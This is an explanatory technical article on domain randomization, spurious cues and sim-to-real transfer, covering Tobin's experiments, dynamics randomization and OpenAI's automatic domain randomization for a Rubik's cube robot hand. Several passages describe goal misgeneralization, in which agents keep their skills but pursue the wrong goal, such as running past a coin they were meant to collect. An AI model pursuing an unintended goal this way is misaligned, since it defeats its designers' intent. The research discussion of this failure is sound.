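# Domain randomization of incidental features and the problem of unknown nuisance variables

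## Incidental features, spurious cues and training in simulated worlds

Domain randomization trains an agent or a vision model in many versions of a simulated world. The designers choose features that can vary while the task stays the same, such as wall colour, lighting or surface friction, and draw new values for them at random in each version. No particular colour or friction then reliably predicts success, so relying on one does little to improve the model's performance. A later variant, automatic domain randomization, widens the range of each feature as the model improves. OpenAI used it in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

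### Learning from reward in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. The environment changes in response and returns a numerical reward. The rule the agent learns for choosing actions from observations is called its policy, and it is now usually a neural network. One run from start to finish is called an episode. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

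In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), each episode places an agent in a new maze of eight by eight cells containing a goal object, such as a red cross. The agent observes a 128 by 128 pixel image and can move up, down, left or right. The step that reaches the object gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the object. Reaching the cross in five moves therefore yields a total of 0.6, while 200 steps without reaching it yield −20.

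Such a total is called the return. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) discount later rewards, as is common, by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. They call one concrete world a "level", which in the example is a particular maze with the cross in a particular cell. Training usually aims for the highest average return over some distribution of levels.

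Brown and Young trained each agent for three million steps per stage. A physical robot taking one step a second would need about five weeks of continuous running, and it would bump into things early in training. In *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, Liu and David (2026) give cost, speed and safety as the reasons for training in simulators. But simulators often ignore or simplify friction, air resistance, changes in light, noise and sensor delay, and a model trained in a simulator learns its errors. They call this problem the sim-to-real gap. Domain randomization is one of the most common ways of trying to overcome it in sim-to-real transfer, which is the use in the physical world of a model trained in simulation.

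### Nuisance variables and spurious cues

Most photographs of cows have grass in the background, and most photographs of penguins have snow. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* to explain what can go wrong when a classifier learns to tell the two animals apart. The background is a nuisance variable, meaning that it can vary between pictures without changing the right answer. It still predicts the right answer well as long as the pictures come from the animals' usual habitats. A classifier that learns "grass means cow" will do well on those pictures but fail on a cow in a snowfield. A nuisance variable that predicts the right answer in training but not afterwards is called a spurious cue.

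The same terms apply to agents. For a robot hand learning to turn a cube, the cube's colour and friction are both nuisance variables. A slippery cube requires a different grip, but the task is the same. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) uses "nuisance" more narrowly, for features whose relationship with the label changes across times or places. Domain randomization needs the wider sense, because designers also vary features that never predicted anything.

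Nothing in the training pictures shows that the grass is the wrong thing to look at. Puli and colleagues point out that any single dataset has one fixed relationship between features and labels, so finding out which relationships are spurious takes information from outside it. Reward has the same limitation. In the red-cross example, a policy that heads for red things makes the same moves in every training maze as a policy that heads for crosses, so the two collect the same return. Training works on differences in return, and the difference between these policies is zero however long training lasts and however many mazes it includes.

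D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that score about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. The score then doesn't determine which predictor training returns. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could produce models that scored alike on ordinary tests but behaved differently on tests of the behaviour that mattered in use.

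Even when the score does not favour one cue over another, an agent's preference between them can be systematic. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It had to choose between the old colour and the old shape, and it chose the colour 89% of the time. Brown and Young ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale, with 108 agents and every pairing of 24 objects, and found that shape usually counted for more than colour. Both groups used the same learning algorithm to train neural networks on pixel images of mazes. The earlier result rests on a single pair of objects, so it is weak evidence about colour in general, but the disagreement is a reason not to guess in advance which cue an agent will pick up.

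Brown and Young's agents had consistent preferences. The researchers gave each object a score, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairings, and correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the rest. Something other than reward had determined the agents' preferences. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, identifies two likely influences. Models tend to learn the spurious cue if it is easier to learn than the relevant feature, or if the relevant feature is noisier. Both conditions seem likely to be common in simulated worlds, where a wall can have the same colour in every frame while the object that matters turns, moves and disappears behind other things.

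### New values and broken correlations

In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways that deployment can differ from training. In diversity shift, a feature takes a value that never occurred in training, as when a cow appears on a beach but all the training pictures showed grass or snow. In correlation shift, the values are all familiar but their connection with the right answer has changed, as when a cow appears in the snow but the cows in training stood on grass.

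Let p(z) be the probability that a feature not causally relevant to the label has the value z in training, and q(z) the same probability at test time. Diversity shift is half the sum of the absolute differences between p(z) and q(z) over the values for which one of the two probabilities is zero. Correlation shift uses the values that occur in both training and test. Each value contributes the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each label given z, multiplied by the square root of p(z)·q(z), and correlation shift is half the total. Both measures run from 0 to 1. Suppose that half the training pictures show a cow on grass and half show a penguin on snow. If every test picture shows a beach, diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0. If the test pictures are still half grass and half snow, but the cows are on snow and the penguins on grass, diversity shift is 0 and correlation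 shift is 1.

The natural remedy for new values is to widen the range in training, so that fewer values are new. That alone does not help when a correlation from training no longer holds. If the training images showed cows on a hundred shades of grass, in every season and light, grass would still predict cows. The training set needs cows without grass, or grass without cows, to weaken that link.

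Experiments on image classifiers partly support the distinction. Ye and colleagues compared 15 specialised training methods with ordinary training on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. No method consistently beat ordinary training on both groups. The three that beat it on diversity shift fell behind on correlation shift, and the two that led on correlation shift did worse than ordinary training on diversity shift.

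Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 methods and more than 100,000 trained models. In one dataset, where the task is to name a shape, they created a spurious correlation by making nearly all the squares red, the ellipses yellow and the hearts blue, with 1% counterexamples. They created unseen values by leaving one colour out of training. The spurious correlation was clearly the harder problem, even with those few counterexamples. But a method that helped with one kind of change also tended to help with the other, and the best performers overall were simple random alterations of the training images.

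The two findings are less opposed than they look. Randomly recolouring images adds new colours and weakens the correlation between colour and shape. Such an alteration can therefore serve as both remedies, but only for the features it changes.

### Losing a skill and pursuing the wrong goal

An agent in an unfamiliar world can fail because it loses its skills and walks into walls, drops the cube or stops moving. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps the abilities it had in training but uses them to pursue a different goal. Their best-known example is a video-game agent that skilfully ran to the end of each level, past the coin it was supposed to collect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, since an agent's failure to collect a coin it cannot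 reach doesn't show whether it was trying to collect it.

New values and broken correlations do not correspond one-to-one with these two failures. Unfamiliar friction is more likely to make an agent lose its skill, and a broken correlation is what exposes a wrong goal, but a broken correlation can also cause a plain mistake, as in the cow classifier. The distinction between the failures matters because fixing one may worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model should make the agent less clumsy in new places. If the agent misjudges which outcomes are worth achieving, the same improvement makes it better at achieving the wrong ones. Langosco and colleagues likewise list training diverse enough to produce robust skills among the preconditions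 of goal misgeneralization.

Recent work suggests that language models can learn spurious cues as they learn a skill. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could search the web or run Python code on a mixture of factual questions and mathematics problems. In some training runs, every factual question carried an irrelevant tag that looked like a label from a web index. When the researchers later put this tag on school mathematics problems, for which a search is useless, the rate of searching rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the tag, 84.4% without), so a test of final answers alone would have missed the habit almost entirely. Code-like tags on the mathematics problems had no comparable effect, and the agents had made little progress on mathematics in training. However, learning the task was not enough to produce a large effect,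 since code-like tags on the factual questions, which the agents did learn to answer, raised searching by at most 3.5 percentage points.

### Named settings and generated worlds

In a hand-built simulator, people specify most of what an agent sees and touches. Liu and David describe graphical simulators, in which people usually specify three-dimensional shapes, material properties, lighting and motion, and a rendering program turns these into images. The mass of an object and the friction of a joint are named numbers, which a designer can randomize by replacing each with a range. Liu and David distinguish visual randomization, which varies features such as textures, backgrounds and light, from dynamics randomization, which varies masses, frictions and contact forces. The settings that designers choose to vary in either category are the randomized parameters.

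A learned model can instead generate the simulated world. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* produces photorealistic worlds from text and image prompts, which a user can explore and reshape in real time. Rivas and Kumar (2026), in *Genie 4 is now available*, announced its opening to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan on 18 November 2026. Such worlds are meant for training agents as well as for entertainment. Introducing an earlier version, Google DeepMind (2024) described the shortage of rich and varied training environments as a long-standing bottleneck for embodied agents. The abstract of the *Genie 3* keynote at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, refers to an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments for training agents.

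In a world generated by a trained model, the floor's apparent friction comes from regularities the model learned in training, not from a coefficient that someone entered. The same is true of how shadows fall and what kind of furniture stands near a door. A user can ask for rain and will probably get it, but has no list of what else changes with it.

Hand-built worlds and ordinary datasets have a milder form of the same problem. Puli and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays. Hospitals take the images in different ways, which datasets rarely record but which leave faint traces that neural networks easily learn. Where the procedure happens to correlate with pneumonia, the trace becomes an unidentified spurious cue. An unknown nuisance variable is one that the designers have not identified and so do not deliberately vary. Domain randomization varies the features on a list, which makes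 them poor predictors of reward. What, if anything, does this do about the unknown ones?

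## How randomizing a feature stops it from serving as a cue

For the features on the list, a short argument shows why domain randomization should work. Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, write an observation as o(x, e). Here x stands for the factors relevant to the task, such as the position of a cube, and e for the incidental ones, such as the cube's texture. The simulator draws x and e independently of each other and renders the image o(x, e), which comes with a right answer y. Training looks for the predictor f with the lowest expected loss:

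E_e E_x E_{y|x,e} [ l( f(o(x, e)), y ) ]

The function l measures the error of a single prediction, and the three E's average it over incidental features, relevant factors and right answers.

Suppose the right answer depends on the cube's position but not on its randomized texture. For any predictor whose output changes with the texture, there is at least one texture, say plain grey, on which its average loss is no higher than its overall average. A predictor that treated every cube as grey would have this loss on all of them, so it would do at least as well as the original. Rabinovitz and colleagues prove a version of this result for networks that handle the relevant and irrelevant features in separate terms, an assumption they call idealistic. A real network receives only pixels and has to learn to tell position from texture.

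With squared error, relying on the texture is worse than useless. Write f(x, e) for the prediction and f̄(x) for its average over all textures at a given position. Then

E[(f(x, e) − y)²] = E[(f̄(x) − y)²] + E[Var_e f(x, e)]

The last term is the variation in predictions that comes from texture alone. Removing it always lowers the loss, so training pushes the predictor towards ignoring texture.

### Independence and range

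This argument doesn't depend on the number of textures. If a coin toss picks between two textures, the texture carries no information about the answer. A hundred shades of grass would still predict cows if cows were usually photographed on grass.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) increased the number of camera viewpoints in a simulated robot arm's training data from 2 to 10, but gave each task its own viewpoint. The policy's success rate on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. The added variety had made the viewpoint a better cue, because the viewpoint now identified the task.

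Xing and colleagues also trained a physical arm on demonstrations of one object from one camera and of another object from a second camera. With the cameras swapped, the arm succeeded 20% of the time and often carried out the wrong instruction. When they added demonstrations of a third object from both cameras, success rose to 75%. Each of the original objects still appeared from only one camera, so weakening the correlation between object and camera, without eliminating it, was apparently enough to improve performance.

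Randomization can even create a spurious cue. Rabinovitz and colleagues studied networks that learn without labels, by matching an image with a later image from the same video and rejecting images from other videos. If the simulator gives each video its own random texture, the network can easily find the right image by matching textures. The right answer then depends on e, and more varied textures make the cue more reliable. They fixed this by rendering the later image again with a newly drawn texture, which kept the textures as varied as before but stopped them from helping with the matching.

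### Randomization as an intervention

Cows and grass appear together in photographs because cows live where grass grows. Statisticians use the term "intervention" for setting a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. To intervene on the background, a photographer would have to move the cow. Someone with a simulator can choose the background at random, and whatever used to link the background to the animal then has no effect.

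Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, explain that domain randomization succeeds by breaking correlations that would let incidental features serve as cues. The random values therefore need not be realistic. A texture that never occurs in deployment can still break a correlation, as long as texture varies in deployment. The visual changes must also leave the reward and the dynamics unchanged. If the task is to reach a red target, changing the target's colour changes the task.

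They also adapt a theorem from causal inference about when training data are enough to identify the direct causes of the reward. The theorem assumes that the reward depends linearly on the underlying variables, with Gaussian noise, and that the data include an intervention on every variable. The second condition is hard to meet, since designers can't deliberately intervene on a cue that nobody has listed.

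### A sign and a lamp

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. In training, a sign points to the correct door 90% of the time and a lamp hangs over the correct door 95% of the time, with independent errors. The two disagree in 14% of episodes, with the lamp right in 9.5% (0.95 × 0.10) and the sign right in 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). The best policy therefore always follows the lamp, and the sign adds no accuracy. This policy scores 95% in training, but only 50% in a deployment where the lamp hangs over a random door.

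If a coin toss places the lamp in training as well as in deployment, the lamp becomes useless as a cue. The best policy then follows the sign and scores 90% in both training and deployment. The designers have given up 5 percentage points in training to gain 40 in deployment. If the lamp had stayed reliable in deployment, they would have given up the 5 points with no benefit.

Giving the lamp a new colour in every episode would not have helped, because its position would still have indicated the door. But the designers don't need to randomize its position every time. If a coin toss places the lamp in a fraction p of the training episodes, and the agent can't tell which ones, the lamp indicates the correct door with probability 0.95 − 0.45p. When p exceeds 1/9, this falls below the sign's 90%, and the best policy is to follow the sign. The designers would have to randomize more often if the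 sign were less reliable. If it were right only 60% of the time, p would have to exceed 7/9.

### The first experiments

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method under its present name, though others had already trained controllers in simulators with varied physics. Their network received one camera image and had to output the position of a particular object on a table. It trained on simulated images, and for each one the simulator redrew:

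- the positions and textures of the objects, including up to ten irrelevant ones
- the textures of the table, the floor, the background and the robot
- the number, position and character of the lights
- the camera's position, angle and field of view
- the noise in the image

The textures were flat colours, gradients and checkerboards, with no attempt at realism. Because an object's colour changed from image to image, only its shape and size could identify it.

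Tobin and colleagues tested the networks on 480 webcam photographs, 60 for each of eight geometric objects. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot arm using two of the best detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables.

They then left out one kind of variation at a time. Without irrelevant objects in training, the error for an object alone on the table hardly changed (1.5 cm instead of 1.3), but with other objects present it rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. The mechanism would explain this, because if the training table never holds more than one object, the model can locate it just as well by finding whatever is on the table as by recognizing its shape. Keeping the camera fixed raised the error for a single object to 2.0 cm, and leaving out image noise made almost no difference. With 10,000 training images, accuracy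 fell markedly when the images contained fewer than 1,000 different textures.

A year earlier, Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, had trained a drone to avoid collisions using only simulated hallways with random textures, lights and furniture. In a real university building it flew 164 metres with 6 collisions. A simpler controller, trained only to detect free space in the same kind of simulated hallway, had 13 collisions over almost the same distance. In a separate test on real images, networks trained on random textures detected free space better than networks trained on a realistic reconstruction of one of the test buildings.

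It is hard to say in general which features most need randomizing. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find cars in street photographs and measured its average precision (100 is perfect). The network scored 73.7 with everything randomized. The score fell to 67.6 with fixed lighting and to 69.0 without random textures on the cars. Leaving out the irrelevant objects lowered it by only about one point, although doing so had greatly worsened the results of Tobin and colleagues.

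Tremblay and colleagues may also have found a case where randomization removed a cue that would have stayed reliable. When set to find nearly all the cars, their detectors trained on randomized scenes raised more false alarms than detectors trained on a careful imitation of the test streets. The team suspected that placing cars at random had removed useful context, such as the regular arrangement of parked cars.

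### Features to ignore and features to adapt to

The argument for ignoring e works only if the right answer doesn't depend on e. This is true of a cube's texture but not of its friction. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore want an agent to behave the same way when visual features are randomized, but to learn to adjust its behaviour when the dynamics are.

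Suppose a robot has to push a box to a mark on the floor. A slippery floor needs a gentle push and a rough floor a hard one, but the two may look identical in a camera image. If they do, a policy that uses only the current image will push equally hard on both and miss the mark on at least one. A policy with memory can compare its first push with the distance the box moved, infer the friction, and correct the next push.

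*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) compares policies with and without memory on a robot arm that pushes an object. Randomizing the physics during training made a policy without memory more robust in simulation, but that policy still couldn't do the task consistently. Two policies that used past observations did about equally well in simulation, but the one with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, did better on the real arm. A policy with neither memory nor randomized training failed completely on the real arm.

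Controllers with memory also need randomization. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) describes recurrent controllers for Cassie, a two-legged robot. Controllers trained with fixed physics did not transfer reliably to the real robot, but the same networks did after training with randomized physics. The randomized controllers' memory encoded important physical parameters. With fixed physics, there would have been no variation in the physics to infer, and a flexible network might have learned to exploit the simulator's quirks instead. More recent systems use the same principle. According to a survey by He and Xu (2026), *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, one four-legged robot infers its conditions from recent history and adapts within a fraction of a second.

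Randomizing a feature that the agent should ignore can also make training harder. Slaoui and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole against backgrounds of random colour. When the backgrounds were drawn from an eighth of all possible colours, the agent learned more slowly than one trained with a fixed white background. When they were drawn from half of all colours, it also ended up performing worse. Its score varied greatly with the background colour, which suggests that it had learned different behaviour for different backgrounds. In a car-racing game with the full range of colours, the agent did not learn the task. The formal argument shows that the best predictor can ignore e, but training does not always find it.

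Slaoui and colleagues got better results by training the agent on a single background and adding a penalty whenever a change of colour altered the network's internal representation. The penalty directly trains the network not to depend on colour, whereas with ordinary randomization the network has to learn this from reward. Both approaches require someone to specify the irrelevant feature in advance.

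### A guarantee and its main assumption

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) derives upper limits on how much performance an agent trained this way can lose in the real world. The paper models the simulator as a family of M worlds that differ only in their physics. The simulator picks one at random for each training episode, and the agent does not observe which. The paper assumes that training finds the policy with the highest average return over the family, that this policy can use everything it has observed so far, and that the real world is one of the M worlds.

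They define the sim-to-real gap as the return of the best possible policy in the real world minus the return of the trained policy there, over an episode of H steps. It can't exceed H. Their main bound for a finite family is of the order of

D · √( M³ · H · log(MH) )

where D limits the expected number of steps that an agent needs to get from any state to any other. Leaving the logarithm aside, the loss per step shrinks in proportion to 1/√H, so the bound for an episode a hundred times as long allows only a tenth of the loss per step. If every two worlds differ clearly in the outcome of at least one action, the total gap grows only with the cube of log H. Without that condition, no policy can guarantee a gap below the order of √(DMH).

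The proof compares the trained policy with one that first experiments, rules out the worlds that don't fit its observations, and then acts on what remains. If this comparison policy loses at most C in every world, the trained policy's average loss over the M worlds is also at most C, because it has the best average return. Its loss is never negative, so its loss in any one world is at most M × C. A policy needs memory to work out which world it is in, so memory is essential here.

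If designers draw friction from a continuous interval, the family is infinite, so the count M no longer applies. Chen and colleagues then require that worlds close to the real one give similar returns, and their bound grows as the probability of drawing such a world falls. Widening a range can therefore help by bringing the real world into the family, but widening it further makes worlds close to the real one rarer in training and weakens the guarantee.

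All these bounds assume that the family contains the real world. Tobin and colleagues expressed this as a hope that, with enough variability, the real world might look like just another variation. In a case described by He and Xu, randomizing the dynamics of four-legged robots was not enough. The engineers first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomized only the remaining uncertainty. If the equations leave out something that a real motor does, varying mass or friction is unlikely to make up for it. Appearances can fall outside the family too. Sadeghi and Levine's drone crashed into a reflective glass door, which had no counterpart in its training hallways.

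### Which features matter for current robot models

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each randomized feature helps such a model. They trained it in simulation to imitate 100 demonstrations per task, then tested it on a real two-armed robot without further training. The five tasks included pressing a bell, stacking bowls and hitting a block with a hammer. The whole study took more than 10,000 real-world trials. The table gives the success rate on the real robot, averaged over the five tasks.

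| Randomized in training | Extent of the variation | Average real success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects | Drawn from 731 objects | 8.4% |
| Lighting | Colour, type, intensity and position | 12.9% |
| Background | 11,000 textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | Up to 1 cm | 20.8% |
| Table height | Up to 3 cm up or down | 26.6% |
| All five | As above | 37.8% |

Varying the table's height by a few centimetres helped more than using 11,000 background textures, even though the real-world tests changed the background, lighting, objects and clutter but not the table's height. Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variation strengthens the connection between what the model sees and how it moves. If the table always has the same height, the model can learn to lower the arm by a fixed amount without using the image. When the height varies, the model does better if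 it adjusts to the height, which it can largely judge from the image without needing memory.

Randomizing more often also helped. When the simulator drew a new background for every frame instead of every episode, real-world success rose by a further 2 to 13 percentage points, depending on the task. The gain was 3 to 8 points for camera position and at most about 2 for lighting. Jin and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overfitting to static scenes. One more specific explanation is that changing the background in every frame makes it independent of the demonstration. With only 100 demonstrations, a policy can otherwise use a constant background to identify the demonstration and therefore the movements to imitate.

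Similar results were also possible without domain randomization. In a separate comparison, Jin and colleagues raised a model's average real-world success rate from 5.6% to 33.4% through additional reinforcement learning in an unrandomized simulator. When they randomized the simulator during this stage, the rate rose to 42.8% instead.

Visible geometry will not be the most important factor in every task. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) reports simulated tests of an excavator that digs obstacles out of soil. Success fell below 70% when training did not randomize soil or obstacle properties, and to about 80% when it did not randomize camera settings. Designers often vary physical properties and camera settings together. *SimVLA* (2026), which trains a mobile robot for kitchen tasks, rotates the camera by up to 5 degrees, draws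 one friction coefficient from 0.7 to 1.0 and another from 0.5 to 1.0, and varies the strength of the motor controllers with a standard deviation of 10%. He and Xu find that designers still choose such numbers largely by trial and error.

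## How automatic domain randomization widens the training worlds

Automatic domain randomization (ADR) replaces part of this trial and error with a rule. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block, using ranges that its engineers tuned manually over several months. A Rubik's cube has faces that turn, stick and lock, so engineers would have had to guess the ranges for many more settings. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) instead let each range grow as long as the model still performed well at its edges.

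They applied the method to two separately trained networks. The vision model uses images from three cameras to estimate the cube's position, orientation and face angles. The control policy receives such estimates, along with the positions of the fingertips, and controls the hand's 20 motorized joints. Ordinary software works out which moves solve the puzzle, and the policy carries them out. Each move either turns the top face by 90 degrees or flips the cube to bring another face to the top, and counts as one success when completed. A training episode ends after 50 successes in a row, or earlier if the hand drops the cube or takes too long over a move.

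### The algorithm

Suppose the simulator has d settings that can vary. ADR keeps a lower boundary aᵢ and an upper boundary bᵢ for each setting, and the simulator draws a value λᵢ uniformly between them. It draws each value independently of the others, so the distribution over worlds is a product:

P(λ) = U(a₁, b₁) × U(a₂, b₂) × … × U(a_d, b_d)

At the start, the two boundaries of every setting coincide, which leaves only one possible world. For the control policy this world used values calibrated on the physical hand. For the vision model all the boundaries began at zero, meaning no randomization. Training then repeats the following steps, given here with the published settings for the control policy:

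1. Half the time, run an ordinary episode. Draw every parameter from its current range and train the policy on what happens.
2. The other half of the time, run a boundary test. Pick one parameter at random, toss a coin to choose its lower or upper boundary, and fix the parameter at exactly that value. Draw all the others as usual.
3. Count the successes in the boundary test and store the number with earlier results for the same boundary.
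4. When a boundary has 240 results, average them. If the average is at least 20 successes, move the boundary outward by 0.02. If it is at most 10, move it inward by 0.02. Otherwise leave it in place. In all three cases, discard the 240 results and start collecting again.

The policy also trains on the boundary tests, so in half of its training episodes one parameter sits at the edge of its range. The vision model doesn't train on its test images, because rendering new ones takes little compute. The vision model's score is the percentage of images for which every output is close enough to the true value, for instance within 5 millimetres for position and 5 degrees for orientation. A boundary moves outward when the score is above 70% and inward when it is below 30%.

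Akkaya and colleagues argued for starting with little variation because a policy that has learned to handle one world can cope with a slightly different one, whereas a beginner faced with every variation at once may rarely succeed and so have little reward to learn from. They also hypothesized that the worlds would eventually become too varied for a network to memorize a solution to each, so a policy with memory would have to learn to adjust to whichever world it was in.

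The rule can miss some failures. A boundary test fixes one parameter at an extreme and lets the rest vary as usual, so it seldom covers a world in which many parameters are extreme together. The rule also relies on an average. If the hand completed all 50 moves in 96 of the 240 tests and dropped the cube immediately in the other 144, the average would be 20, which is enough to widen the range.

### Entropy as a measure of variety

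To track how far the ranges have grown, Akkaya and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A uniform distribution has a density of one divided by its width, and its entropy is the logarithm of the width. ADR entropy is the average over all the parameters:

entropy = (1/d) × [ log(b₁ − a₁) + … + log(b_d − a_d) ]

The entropy is measured in nats per dimension, meaning that it uses natural logarithms. It is zero if every range has a width of 1, negative if the ranges are narrower, and minus infinity for the single starting world. Doubling the width of every range adds log 2, or about 0.69, while doubling one range out of 36 adds about 0.02.

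The exponential of the entropy is the geometric mean of the range widths. Two ranges of widths 0.5 and 2 therefore have the same entropy as two ranges of width 1, even though they produce different worlds. The entropy does not include features without a parameter, so it can keep rising while those features stay the same.

### What one boundary costs

The widths are in the algorithm's own units, and for each parameter the engineers wrote a formula that turns λ into a physical quantity. For the size of the cube it is

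size = default size × exp(0.15 × λ)

Suppose the upper boundary moves from 0 to 0.4. At 0.02 per update and 240 results per update, this takes at least 20 updates and 4,800 boundary results. It takes more if some averages fall between 10 and 20, or if the boundary retreats on the way. When the boundary reaches 0.4, the largest possible cube is exp(0.06) ≈ 1.06 times the default size. The default cube has three 1.9-centimetre pieces along each side, so its side is 5.7 centimetres, and the largest cube's side is about 6.05 centimetres.

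Those 4,800 results are only a small part of the training. The published list of parameters for the Rubik's cube policy has 36 entries, some of which stand for several parameters. Even with one parameter per entry, there would be 72 boundaries, and each boundary test would have a 1 in 72 chance of picking the upper limit on cube size. Collecting 4,800 results for that limit would take about 346,000 boundary tests on average, along with the same number of ordinary episodes. ADR therefore needs a great deal of simulation, although the other 71 boundaries can move in the meantime and the policy learns from every episode.

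The same change in λ can have a much larger effect on other parameters. At λ = 0.4, the cube's sliding friction is about 1.5 times its default, and its rolling and spinning friction about 2.2 times, because the engineers gave these formulas larger coefficients. The coefficients affect how fast each physical range can grow. Two lists of parameters with different formulas could therefore have equal entropy but very different amounts of physical variation.

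### Who writes the list

For the control policy, the parameters included:

- the size and mass of the cube
- friction, damping and the details of contact between surfaces
- the stiffness and length of the hand's tendons
- the strength of the motors and the slack in their gears
- delays in carrying out commands
- noise in the policy's actions and observations

The 33 entries in the vision list covered the position, angle and field of view of the cameras, the number and brightness of the lights, the colour and shininess of materials, and image effects such as contrast, tint and grain.

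People chose all of these parameters. The list for the policy that turned a plain block had 20 entries, and the engineers extended and subdivided it for the Rubik's cube, for example by giving the cube and the robot separate friction parameters. The physics simulator did not model command delays or slack in the gears, so the engineers wrote code to model them and then gave the new parameters to ADR.

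The engineers also had to correct the original simulation. In it, the two outer joints of each finger bent by about the same amount, while on the real hand one bent before the other. The engineers noticed this by comparing recordings and fixed it by adding simulated tendons and pulleys. ADR could not have made this correction, because it could widen the ranges of existing parameters but not add parts to the model.

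OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), claims that ADR "removes the need for domain knowledge". This is an exaggeration. ADR removes the need to know how wide a range should be, but someone still has to know that gears have slack, decide that the slack might matter, and write the formula through which it varies. Akkaya and colleagues are more careful in the technical paper, where they acknowledge that ADR cannot randomize effects that the simulator does not model. They tried to cover such effects with a separate technique, in which untrained neural networks disturb the hand and the cube at random, but it has its own limits.

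Experiments can help people decide which features to vary. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a study that built robot datasets with controlled kinds of variety. Camera position and the arrangement of objects mattered most, and using this result to select existing demonstrations improved real-world performance by up to 70%. But such a study can only rank the features its designers thought to compare.

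### Other ways of choosing the distribution

ADR needs no further data from the real robot once it has a starting world, but it uses half of its episodes for boundary tests. Other methods make different trade-offs. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) keeps the ranges fixed and learns which worlds within them to use most. Its method is also abbreviated ADR, but here ADR always means OpenAI's. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) introduces DORAEMON, which makes the distribution as broad as it can while the agent still succeeds often enough. SimOpt, from *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018), and DROPO (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) use measurements from a real robot.

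| Method | What determines the distribution | What people supply besides the parameter list |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | Average performance at each boundary | A starting world and two performance thresholds |
| Active domain randomization | How differently the agent behaves in a reference world | Fixed ranges and the reference world |
| DORAEMON | The share of episodes that succeed | Outer limits and a test of success |
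| SimOpt | Agreement with new runs on the real robot | A starting distribution and robot time between training rounds |
| DROPO | Agreement with recorded movements of the real robot | A starting guess and the recordings |

None of these methods can add a parameter to the list.

Active domain randomization addresses a weakness of uniform sampling, which spends as much time on easy worlds as on hard ones. In a simulated moon-landing game, Mehta and colleagues varied the strength of the main engine from 8 to 20, where weaker engines make landing harder. Agents trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than agents trained on all of it. Since designers rarely know in advance which worlds are hard, the method runs the agent in both a proposed world and the reference world. A second network learns to distinguish the two runs, and the component that proposes worlds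 earns a reward when they are easy to distinguish.

However, different behaviour is an imperfect sign of difficulty. Even a perfect agent would behave differently with a weak engine, because it should fire the engine earlier. Other methods select worlds by regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own, which is a closer measure of how much the agent can improve.

DORAEMON states the aim of widening as an optimization problem:

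maximize the entropy of the distribution, subject to a success rate of at least α

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their experiments. The method judges a slightly broader distribution by reweighting episodes the agent has already completed. If the new distribution would make an episode's parameter values twice as likely, that episode counts double. One episode can therefore help set the ranges of all the parameters, whereas a boundary result in ADR helps set only one boundary. The method limits how far the distribution can change in a single update. If the success rate falls below α, it searches for a nearby distribution on which the agent does better.

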